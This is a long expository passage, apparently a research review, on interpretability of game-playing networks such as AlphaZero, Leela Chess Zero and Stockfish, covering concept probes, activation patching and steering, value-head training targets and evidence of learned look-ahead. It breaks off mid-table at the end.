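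The most informative measure also has limited practical use, because it requires retraining the network, and anyone who has done that can have the two versions play each other.

### Forced wins in Hex

Researchers can also set up positions in which only a player who applies the concept will win. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex. Players take turns filling cells on a board, 9 × 9 in this study, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. The simplest of the study's nine concepts is the bridge, in which a player can connect two pieces by filling either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

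For each concept, the researchers built 2,500 boards for probing and about 100 for testing behaviour. On a bridge test board, the opponent fills one of the two cells and threatens to win. The agent wins if it fills the other cell and loses if it plays anywhere else.

As a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and fitted new probes to the resulting activations. The rearrangement keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. Probes fitted to activations from the real boards were clearly more accurate. Concepts that could win immediately were most readable in the last layers, while those that could help only later in the game were most readable in the middle layers.

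By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for every concept that helps to connect pieces. The tree search started passing them before the policy head did on its own, and behaviour started improving before probe accuracy did. The researchers conclude that the search finds the concepts and the network then learns them, because training teaches the policy head to match the search's choices.

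This order fits the way AlphaZero learns, but the tests may exaggerate it. Search can find a forced win by trying moves, even if the agent has no concept of a bridge. All the tests also have the same basic solution, blocking an opponent who is about to win, so an agent with a general habit of blocking could pass many of them. The researchers didn't check whether the agent failed on the same boards where a probe misclassified the concept, so the link between representation and behaviour remains a correlation.

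The agent did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. Probes detected them less accurately than most other concepts, and at the end of training the agent still filled a dead cell in about a quarter of the tests. This may not be a failure of understanding, because a wasted move does no harm in a position that is already won.

### Removing features from Leela

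Lin and colleagues tested causes more directly. After decomposing Leela's BT4 network into sparse features, they changed individual features and recorded how the probabilities of the moves responded. If a feature has activation *a* and direction **w**, the edited activations are

**h**′ = **h** + α*a***w**

so setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution.

In the main example, White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent, less than the 35.8 percent it gives a pawn capture on g7. Even so, the network solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

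| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying information from the bishop's square to h7 | 23.4% |
| Reverse the contribution of the same three features (α = −2) | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for squares that an enemy rook defends from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

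The first three edits have the effects a chess player would expect. The mating move becomes less likely when the network's activations no longer indicate the bishop's support, or when they indicate that the rook defends h7.

The g2 pawn is more surprising because it plays no part in the checkmate. Here the researchers could compare editing the activations with changing the board itself, and the results nearly match. This is good evidence that edited activations are still meaningful to the network, at least for this feature. There is no such check for the reversed bishop features, and α = −2 does more than remove them, so the network normally relies on them less than the fall to 0.7 percent suggests.

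Lin and colleagues attribute the pawn's effect to its defence of White's queen on h3. Without the pawn, they argue, there is more reason to move the queen. But when they removed the pawn feature, the probability of the other likely queen move fell from 26.1 to 0.3 percent. When they reversed the feature for queen exchanges, which they take to be the link between the pawn and the queen, the probability of the mating move rose by only 3.6 percentage points. The pawn feature affects the choice of move, but most of its effect remains unexplained.

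The paper's other worked examples are also individual positions, and the sparse features don't capture everything the original layers compute. Measured across many positions, BT4's two most likely moves shared an average of only 7 percent of their most influential features. A feature that is essential for one move may therefore have little to do with another, or with the network's evaluation of the position.

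### Testing a concept's part in the value output

Most of these experiments measured moves or playing strength. The exception is the analysis of piece values in the retrained Stockfish networks, which shows that training on bishop-pair positions affects the evaluation itself. Retraining AlphaZero in the same way would be harder, because its search would still reach the omitted positions during self-play and the policy head would learn from the results. Retraining would also show what the value head learns from such positions, not how the original network evaluates them.

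An accurate probe of layer 20 can show only that the value head could use a concept. The policy head takes the same layer as input, so the information might be there only for choosing moves.

Amnesic probing could test separately whether the value head and the policy head use a concept. Researchers would remove the concept from a layer, confirm that a newly fitted probe can't find it, and record the average change in the value output and in the move probabilities. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much change to expect from damage to the layer alone. They would need to repeat this at several layers because, in the pretrained models that Jiang studied, the layer where a concept was most readable was never the one where removing it did the most harm. The same could well be true of material in AlphaZero, which becomes less readable in the later layers.

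Behavioural tests could compare positions that differ as little as possible, such as the same attack with and without a defending pawn. The network's value estimate should change by about as much as the pawn changes the expected result. These tests need no access to the activations, and both positions can come from real games. However, the pinned queen shows why a pair will rarely differ in only one concept.

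Sparse features allow the most specific test, since researchers can remove a single feature on a single square. Lin and colleagues have already found two features that respond to high and low predicted values. Tracing which earlier features activate them would show what feeds into the evaluation, whether or not it matches a human concept.

Editing the activations could also test the concept weights from the value regression, which so far rest on correlation alone. Suppose king safety has a weight of 0.3. If the network's value really depends on king safety to that degree, raising king safety by one standard deviation in the activations, with the other concepts unchanged, should raise the value of a level position by about 0.29. If the value rose by only 0.05, most of the weight would come from features correlated with king safety. Researchers could try this on Leela's public networks.

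## Why do the weights change when the reward for winning does not?

AlphaZero's value head learns to predict the results of games that AlphaZero plays against itself. As AlphaZero's play improves, the same position leads to different results, so the correct prediction changes and the concept weights can shift, even though a win is always worth +1. The weights can also shift because the predictions become more accurate or more confident, or because weight moves between correlated concepts. The published weight curves don't fully separate these causes, and they can't show whether the network has one stable objective or a changing collection of heuristics.

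### What the value head learns to predict

Suppose again that games from a position end in a win 50 percent of the time, a draw 30 percent and a loss 20 percent, so the average result is 0.3. For any prediction *v*, the average squared error has two parts:

average of (*z* − *v*)² = variance of *z* + (average of *z* − *v*)²

The variance here is 0.61, and no prediction can reduce it, so the error is lowest when *v* equals the average result, 0.3. Predicting 0.3 gives an error of 0.61, predicting 0 gives 0.70, and predicting 1 gives 1.10.

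That average depends on who is playing. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes *v* as an estimate of the expected result under AlphaZero's current policy, its current way of choosing moves. During training, the tree search finds better moves than the policy head would choose alone, and the value head then learns from the results of that better play. More accurate values improve the next searches, so play improves and the expected result changes again.

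The reward stays fixed throughout. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), it is also not discounted in longer games, so a win after 200 moves counts as much as a win after 20.

The training target also changes as the players improve. McGrath and colleagues calculate that training goes through a million self-play positions in fewer than 250 steps, so leftover games from the random early stage can't explain why king safety gains most of its weight only after about 32,000 steps.

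Two features of self-play make the target harder to learn. AlphaZero varies its training games by adding noise to the policy head's move probabilities and picking the first 30 moves (15 by each side) partly at random. The value head therefore learns the results of slightly weaker play than AlphaZero is capable of. Each game also has only one result, however many positions it contains. If the variance is 0.61, estimating a position's average result to within 0.1 would take about 240 independent games. AlphaZero can't play that many games from every position, so the network has to generalise from similar positions. Trudeau and Bowling argue that this shortage of independent results slows the value head's training.

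### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented, and they are for positions with equal material in which the opponent's king is exposed and the player's king is safe.

| Players | Win | Draw | Loss | Correct value | King safety weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attackers and defenders | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Strong attackers, weak defenders | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.69 |
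| Strong attackers and defenders | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.31 |

To get the weights, let king safety be 1 in these positions and 0 when both kings are equally safe, and set *b* to zero. The value regression then needs tanh(*w*) = *v*, which gives

*w* = ½ ln((1 + *v*) / (1 − *v*)).

Weak players can't exploit an exposed king, so it has no effect on their results. Once they learn to attack, king safety becomes important. Once they also learn to defend, the weight on king safety falls by more than half. The weight rises and then falls even though the reward is the same and the predictions are perfect in all three rows.

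AlphaZero's own games show that the expected result depends on the quality of play. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, recorded how well White scored when a trained AlphaZero played itself. In standard chess, White scored 54.1 percent in games from the end of training, 51.8 percent with one second per move and 50.8 percent with one minute per move. On the value head's scale, the starting position was worth 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. White's score also fell at both steps under all nine other rule sets in the study. Some of the first drop may come from the extra randomness in training games, but the one-second and one-minute games varied the moves in the same way.

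The players' relative strength matters too. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting that adjusts Leela's predictions for the opponent. Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* gives an example in which the opponent's rating is set 400 Elo points lower, which leads Leela to suggest sharper play. The aim is still to score as well as possible, but a risky attack has a better expected result against someone who is likely to defend badly.

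### Four causes of a shift in the weights

The worked example assumes perfect predictions, so only the players' strength can change the weight. In real training, at least three other factors can also change it.

Better estimation can move the weights even if the players stay the same. At the start of training, none of the six concept weights differs detectably from zero, whatever effect the concepts have on results. As the value head learns which positions lead to wins, the weights approach those that best describe the results. McGrath and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the network, to a tenth of its initial value after 100,000 steps. With smaller changes, the estimates average over more games and become less noisy. This may partly explain why the piece values approach their conventional ratios at about 128,000 steps.

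The value head can also become more confident, which scales up all the weights. If the network starts to use a feature that isn't on the list, the listed concepts that correlate with it can gain or lose weight even though the network computes none of them.

These causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Effect on the six concept weights | Effect on the piece-value ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimation | Each can change separately | Can change |
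| Stronger players | Each can change separately | Can change |
| More confident output | All grow by about the same factor | None |
| Correlated concepts | Some gain weight while others may lose it | Can change |

The order in which the weights rise already showed that confidence can't be the only cause. The piece-value ratios, which confidence doesn't affect, also change during training. According to ChessBase, material becomes less important later in training as king safety becomes more important, and a common factor can't raise one weight while lowering another. Confidence could still account for part of the growth in the weights of king safety, threats and mobility, which all rise at around the same time.

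Better estimates and stronger players are harder to tell apart as causes, because the value regression is fitted only to the value head's output. Suppose king safety has a weight of 0.05 at 16,000 steps. The players may not yet be able to exploit an exposed king, in which case 0.05 is correct, or they may already win more often against exposed kings but the value head's output doesn't yet fully reflect that.

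Fitting a second regression to game results would help to distinguish these cases. Researchers could have each checkpoint play itself many times from the same set of positions, then fit the six concepts to the results *z* instead of the value output *v*. If king safety had a weight of 0.05 in both regressions, the checkpoint would be playing too weakly for king safety to affect results much. If it had a weight of 0.3 in the regression on results, the value head would be lagging behind the checkpoint's play. Tomašev and colleagues derived the piece values they published in 2020 from a regression on AlphaZero's game results, but only for fully trained networks, so the comparison is missing for the period when the weights change most.

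Correlated concepts are a problem for both regressions. Refitting the model with one concept left out at a time would show how much of its weight shifts to the others, but it wouldn't reveal features that nobody has listed.

### Positions from human games

McGrath and colleagues used the same human games at every checkpoint, so a change in the positions cannot explain the change in the weights either. If they had used each checkpoint's own games, the weights could have changed simply because later games contained fewer exposed kings or smaller material leads.

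As with the probes, using human positions has the disadvantage that they are unfamiliar to the early checkpoints, so a weight at 4,000 steps partly reflects how the network generalises to them. The weight may later change because self-play begins to reach positions like those in human games, which improves the network's estimates of their value.

This kind of error can persist even when a network plays very well. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero learned to play optimally, but its value head was often wrong in positions it had rarely or never visited, and sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a won position. In one example, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

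### Evidence that AlphaZero's play changed

Kramnik judged the checkpoints' games before seeing the other results, so the weight curves can't have influenced him. Besides the early errors with material and attacks, he noticed that by 128,000 steps the network could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend against the attack and win with the extra material. If he is right, the same attack would have had different results at different checkpoints, much as in the worked example.

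We can't tell from his assessment whether the weights changed because the network's value estimates improved or because its play did. A network that misjudges attacks plays worse as a result, so the two improve together. He also studied games between different checkpoints, whereas the value head is trained on games a network plays against itself. A sacrifice that beats the 32,000-step network might fail against an equal opponent.

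Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues suggest this is because the policy head gives similar probabilities to most moves early in training, so the search spreads its simulations widely and can't look far ahead. It can find short tactics, but the benefits of a positional plan may appear only many moves later.

To test this, Kramnik chose ten tactical and ten positional openings, all equal according to opening theory. The researchers had checkpoints play 100 games from each opening, at about one second per move. The results are those of the later checkpoint.

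| Match | Openings | Win | Draw | Loss | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later checkpoint's lead is larger in the tactical openings in both matches, but only by 22 and 29 Elo points. In the first match, it scores 89.1 percent in the tactical openings and 87.7 percent in the positional ones. Chance could explain that gap even if all 2,000 games were independent. They probably aren't, because AlphaZero plays almost the same way from the same position each time, so the effective sample is closer to ten openings of each kind.

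Draws may explain the rest. Positional openings produce more of them, which pulls the stronger side's score towards 50 percent. Without the draws, the pattern reverses, with the 128,000-step network winning 91 percent of the decisive games in the positional openings and 81 percent in the tactical ones. McGrath and colleagues call the Elo differences circumstantial evidence, but even that seems too strong. The matches clearly show that AlphaZero became much stronger, but they provide little evidence about the order in which it acquired its skills.

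### Changing the rules or the reward

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on standard chess and nine variants. Most of the variants change how the pieces move, but one changes the reward for stalemate, which occurs when a player has no legal move and isn't in check. Stalemate is a draw in standard chess, but in this variant the player who forces it wins.

The researchers estimated piece values, again in pawns, from the results of 10,000 games played under each set of rules at one second per move.

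| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

When pawns can move sideways, the other pieces lose between 38 and 47 percent of their value in pawns, although the reward for each kind of ending is the same. Pawns are more useful under this rule, so every other piece is worth fewer of them. When stalemate counts as a win, the reward changes, but the pieces lose only 3 to 15 percent. The rook loses the full 15 percent, but it also loses 11 percent when the only change is a ban on castling. The size of a shift in piece values is therefore poor evidence of whether the reward changed.

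Some of the differences in piece values between variants may come from sampling, since each variant has its own sample of self-play positions, and the table of values gives no margins of error. Scoring stalemate differently is also a mild change to the reward. Kramnik judged its overall effect minor, because the weaker side can almost always defend without relying on stalemate. A change that affected more games might have changed the piece values much more.

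A different reward could also make material less important relative to king safety, as happened in AlphaZero's training without a change in reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player who is a pawn up wins 40 percent of games, draws 50 percent and loses 10 percent, and that a player attacking an exposed king has the same chances. Both advantages are worth 0.3, which corresponds to a weight of 0.31. If slow wins and losses then count only half as much, and games with an extra pawn are always slow while attacks are always quick, the extra pawn's weight falls to 0.15 and king safety keeps its weight of 0.31.

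*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes a system whose reward can change during training, for example to one that gives more for a quick win. Its network predicts how the game will end, and a separate step converts that prediction into a reward. If AlphaZero worked this way, researchers could see whether the prediction or the reward had changed. AlphaZero's value head combines the two in a single number, but we know from the training procedure that the reward was constant.

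Weights can also vary within a program that never learns during play. Stockfish's handwritten formula gives king safety much more weight in the middlegame than in the endgame, but its purpose in both phases is to find moves that win.

### What each explanation would have to predict

Changing weights are compatible with a stable objective, because even a perfect estimate of the expected result would have changing weights while the players improve. Convergence to familiar piece values doesn't show that the objective is stable either, because those values largely reflect the rules of chess. A blog post on Lichess describes games in which Stockfish used its normal search but a completely random evaluation. Piece values estimated from those games were 1.83 for a knight, 2.18 for a bishop, 3.56 for a rook and 5.09 for a queen. These are well below the usual values because the play was poor, but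 the pieces are in the right order even though the evaluation contained no information about them.

If the six-term formula replaced AlphaZero's whole network for evaluating positions and were trained on game results, the evaluator would be only a collection of heuristics. Training would still adjust the formula's weights as the players improved, and the weights would settle once their play stabilized. Both explanations therefore predict the kind of curves that McGrath and colleagues published.

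The explanations are testable only if they make different predictions about particular positions. If the network estimates the expected result, its evaluation should follow that result even when a familiar concept suggests otherwise. For example, an exposed king should stop lowering the evaluation once the opponent has no pieces left to attack it, even in types of position that are rare in self-play. If the network relies on a rule such as "an exposed king is bad", its evaluation of those positions should remain too low.

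Researchers could also follow the value over the course of a game. If *v* is the expected result, it shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, once we account for the change of perspective after each move. If the value fell by 0.1 on average over the next ten moves whenever the opponent's king was exposed, the network would be overrating the advantage of facing an exposed king at the current players' level. Repeating this test at each checkpoint would help separate better estimation from stronger play, because an accurate estimate shouldn't drift however weak the players are.

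Games with known solutions allow a more direct check. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compares learned values with exact ones in Connect Four and in Hex on a 7 × 7 board, with AlphaZero as one of the methods. Chess has exact solutions only for endgames with few pieces. Even there, an exact value assumes perfect play, while AlphaZero's target is the average result of its own imperfect games. If the defender makes a losing mistake in a fifth of games from a theoretically drawn position and the attacker never does, the exact value is 0 but the correct prediction is 0.2.

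Errors alone wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a network that estimates the expected result will also make mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Supporters of the heuristics explanation have to say in advance which rules the network uses, where they should fail and in which direction. Otherwise, they could account for any error by adding another rule. Supporters of the stable-objective explanation could similarly blame any error on a shortage of training data, so they have to say how quickly the errors should shrink as the network sees more positions of that type, and whether the improvement should carry over to positions it has not seen.

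## Does the trained network follow one objective or a collection of heuristics?

AlphaZero's network probably combines look-ahead with heuristics rather than following one objective, though the closest tests so far used Leela's network instead. In difficult tactical positions, Leela's network represents future moves and its choice of move depends on those representations, so it isn't only a collection of rules about the current position. But a general tendency towards safe play can override the moves that look-ahead supports, even when they force checkmate. The full engine comes closer to pursuing a single objective, because its tree search corrects nearly all of these mistakes.

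### Three hypotheses and where they disagree

The two explanations predict different behavior in positions where a familiar rule conflicts with the likely result. Suppose White is behind in material and has an exposed king, but can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. A network that estimates the expected result should output a value close to +1 and choose the sacrifice, while one that applies only rules about the current position should output a low value and choose a safer move.

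A third hypothesis is that the training target is fixed and the network approximates it with both heuristics and look-ahead, so its output depends on which contributes more in a given position. This could explain almost any result, so it needs a specific prediction to be testable. When the network chooses a safer move over the winning one, its activations should still represent the winning line, and weakening the heuristic that favors the safer move should make the network choose the winning one.

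The answer may also differ between the value head, the policy head and the full engine. The policy head outputs move probabilities without using the value head's output. The engine uses both heads, and its tree search scores checkmates and draws exactly, regardless of the network's evaluation.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) presented the first detailed evidence of look-ahead in Leela. They studied the policy head of a 15-layer transformer, without tree search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since these might not require look-ahead, and the ones that the main network got wrong. About 22,500 remained.

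In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Each side's turn counts as a move here, so the checkmate is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If this made the correct move less likely, the network had been using information in the replaced activations.

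They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, replacing the activations of the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination.

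A second experiment traced how this information reaches the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, that set how much information flows from one square to the other. In one head of layer 12, the researchers set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

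Other heads follow the movement of a particular type of piece. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed. The network could still represent the move but had less information about its consequences. In 60 percent of puzzles, blocking the heads for the type of piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect.

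Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination. It takes the activations at the first move's destination and at each candidate square, multiplies them by learned matrices and scores how well they match. Its accuracy reached 92 percent after layer 12, compared with 15 percent on a network with random parameters.

The patching and attention experiments matter most here because they show that the output depends on the information, not just that a probe can read it. But they cover a narrow set of positions. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happens in 47 percent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

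The abstract of the conference version describes look-ahead in Leela's "policy and value network", but the interventions above all measured the probability of a move. They don't show whether look-ahead has the same influence on the value output.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes detected the seventh move's destination more accurately than in a random network, but their accuracy was low, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

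Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, in which Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Replacing the activations for the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Lin and colleagues also used three quantitative measures to report parallel reasoning in Leela, which they consider consistent with the design of the policy head.

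### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

The same results could come from a network that has learned long patterns without any general method of looking ahead. A commenter argued this under a 2024 forum post by Jenner with the same title as the paper. A network might learn that the knight move to g6 works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach h4, then learn exceptions, such as a bishop that can drop back to block the check. The network would need information about h4 to apply the pattern, so patching h4 would change its output too.

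The commenter thinks the difference is how well the ability generalises. A network that looks ahead could combine familiar moves in a new way, while one that relies on patterns would need to have trained on that combination or a close variant.

The commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate. The checkmate examples would leave out one type of tactic that the move examples include. If the network looks ahead, it could still predict the checkmate by following the moves it knows. Jenner replied that a network could pass this test for a narrow tactic simply because both predictions share most of their computation. Jenner thinks pattern recognition and general look-ahead lie on a spectrum, with Leela somewhere in the middle.

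Cruz's results support an answer between a single objective and a collection of heuristics. The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth when the same arrangement of squares occurs later in the line. This reuse is hard to explain if the network stores each tactic separately. But the head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate than in other puzzles. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. A general search algorithm shouldn't depend so much on the type of position. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

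This dispute has limited bearing on whether the network follows one objective or a collection of heuristics. Even if the network only recognizes long patterns, those patterns involve what will happen after several moves, which goes beyond rules such as "keep the king sheltered". But recognizing them isn't the same as having an internal goal of winning.

### Winning moves that later layers override

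Sandmann and colleagues studied how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. To get move probabilities from layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result through the policy head. This is a version of the "logit lens", a technique from research on language models.

When the policy head was applied to intermediate layers, playing strength rose steadily with depth, even though the head was never trained on those layers. In a tournament between the layers, the policy from layer 5 had a rating of 993, the one from layer 10 had 1,082, and the full network had 2,268, so most of the improvement comes from the last few layers.

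The network's preferred move can change several times across its layers. In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice first became the top choice in layer 6. A queen check that loses the queen replaced it in layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move had a probability of 52 percent in layer 12. The final output gave the sacrifice 88 percent.

In other puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the correct move but the final output doesn't. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles", although "overridden" describes them better, since the network still represents the winning line. They collected 8,648 of them using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. In each puzzle, the full network had to give every later move by the player a probability above 50 percent once the earlier correct moves had been played. The network could therefore complete the line after the first move.

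The overridden moves are usually checks, captures or both, and the winning lines they begin include a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of the puzzles. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those end within two of the player's moves.

Overridden puzzles are a minority even among tactical positions. The network solved 88.6 percent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The published figures imply that about 450 of the rest were overridden and about 700 were not solved at any layer.

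Some layers favour checks and captures in general, so an intermediate layer might pick a winning sacrifice by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the overridden puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move's destination with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

They also tested whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the correct move. Cutting the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 5.8 percent for cutting the strongest other weight in the same head. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head raised the figure from 29.9 to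 44.4 percent.

These percentages are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead produced a substantial share of the overridden solutions, but some of the others could still come from lucky guesses or simpler patterns.

### The shift towards safe play

To find out what replaces the winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change the Stockfish 8 terms. For a concept *c*, position *s* and layer ℓ, the layer's preference is

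Δ*c*ℓ = Σ πℓ(*m*) × [*c*(*s* after *m*) − *c*(*s*)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves *m*, and πℓ(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to each. It is the average change in the concept if we picked a move at random using those probabilities.

Suppose there are only two moves, with invented numbers: a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 20 centipawns, and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a middle layer gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 = −8. If the final layer gives them 20 and 80 percent, its preference is +4. The measure uses only the probabilities and Stockfish's formula, so it avoids the problems of fitting a probe.

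The researchers averaged each layer's move probabilities over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the probabilities shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. By the final layer, the preferences for the two safe concepts and the two aggressive ones were similar.

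This shift doesn't establish that the network evaluates king safety as Stockfish defines it, because a layer that finds better moves for other reasons may also end up with safer kings. The shift also coincides with the largest improvement in playing strength, so the safer preferences may well contribute to the network's strength in ordinary positions.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues tested the causal role of these preferences with activation steering. They calculated which small changes to a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for a concept. Averaging these changes over many positions and all 64 squares gave a direction **u** with 768 coordinates and length 1. They then edited the activations of every square:

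**h**′ = **h** + α*n***u**

where *n* is the average length of the layer's activations. A negative α makes the network favour the concept less.

The best setting, layer 13 with α = −0.5, reduced the network's preference for countering the opponent's threats. The edit was half as long as a typical activation. On the general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved, which raised its solve rate from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. When the researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, the solve rate averaged 92.4 percent. Edits along random directions improved the solve rate much less.

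They then applied the same setting to the large set of overridden puzzles, excluding the 53 that were also in the general set, and it recovered 71.7 percent of the rest. This is the strongest evidence that a tendency towards safe play causes many of the overrides, because the researchers had not tuned the setting on those puzzles.

But steering also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than restore solutions that had been overridden. It may make the network more likely to play checks, captures and sacrifices. Such moves are usually correct in puzzles, so the improvement would not be evidence that safe play had been the obstacle.

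Concepts that better identify checks, captures, sacrifices and quiet moves tend to be better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering overridden puzzles. However, three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicts. The exception was the player's own king safety, which was only slightly better than predicted and improved the solve rate only in the last layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general tendency to avoid risk than for king safety in particular.

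The paper reports overridden puzzles in several other Leela networks but includes causal tests on only one network. Its Stockfish terms are also stand-ins for the network's own representation of safety, which is unknown.

### The value head and the training target

Neither the policy head nor the value head detects the win in the puzzle position itself. In 97.0 percent of the overridden puzzles, the value head gave a higher win probability after the correct move than after the policy head's move, but this compares two later positions, so it does not show that the heads disagree about the puzzle position.

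| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win probability after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

For the overridden puzzles, subtracting losses from wins gives an average value of −0.15, although the player to move has a winning line.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the value head reflects the moves the policy head is likely to choose. They averaged the value head's win probabilities after each legal move, weighting them by the policy head's probabilities. The result was 23.0 percent, close to the 21.6 percent the value head gave for the position itself. More than half of that average came from the correct move, which had a policy probability of only 16.9 percent.

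The estimate is consistent but still inaccurate. The value head learns from games in which tree search chooses the moves, and search would usually find the win. When the researchers ran the self-play search with its original settings on each overridden puzzle, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. Combined with the value head's estimate of 75.6 percent after the correct move, this implies that the player should win roughly 70 percent of such games. An output of 21.6 percent is therefore far too low, even as a prediction of results under AlphaZero-style self-play.

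The policy head is also trained to match the visit counts, so training on these positions would have favoured the winning move. The second-to-last layer was closer to the visit counts than the final layer in 77.5 percent of overridden puzzles, but in only 7.3 percent of solved ones. The final layer usually improves the output but makes it worse in an unusual minority of positions. The researchers conclude that the network learned a preference that suits its training games and applies it in positions where it doesn't fit.

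For the policy head, this fits the third hypothesis best. Leela's network depends on future moves, which a network that held only heuristics about the current position shouldn't do. Its errors also lean towards quiet moves more consistently than they should if it were estimating the best move with random errors. A weaker form of the stable-objective explanation remains possible, in which a fixed target shaped the network but the network doesn't compute that target accurately everywhere.

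The published steering results cover only moves, so it is less clear why the value head gives low values in the overridden puzzles. The same tendency towards safe play could be the cause. Researchers could test this by applying the same edit and recording the value output. If the value rose in the overridden puzzles and stayed accurate elsewhere, the policy and value heads would probably share the tendency.

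### What tree search repairs

The full engine plays the correct move in almost all overridden puzzles if it has enough time. The table gives its success rate for different search limits, using the policy from either the final layer or the one before it.

| Search limit in positions | Final layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
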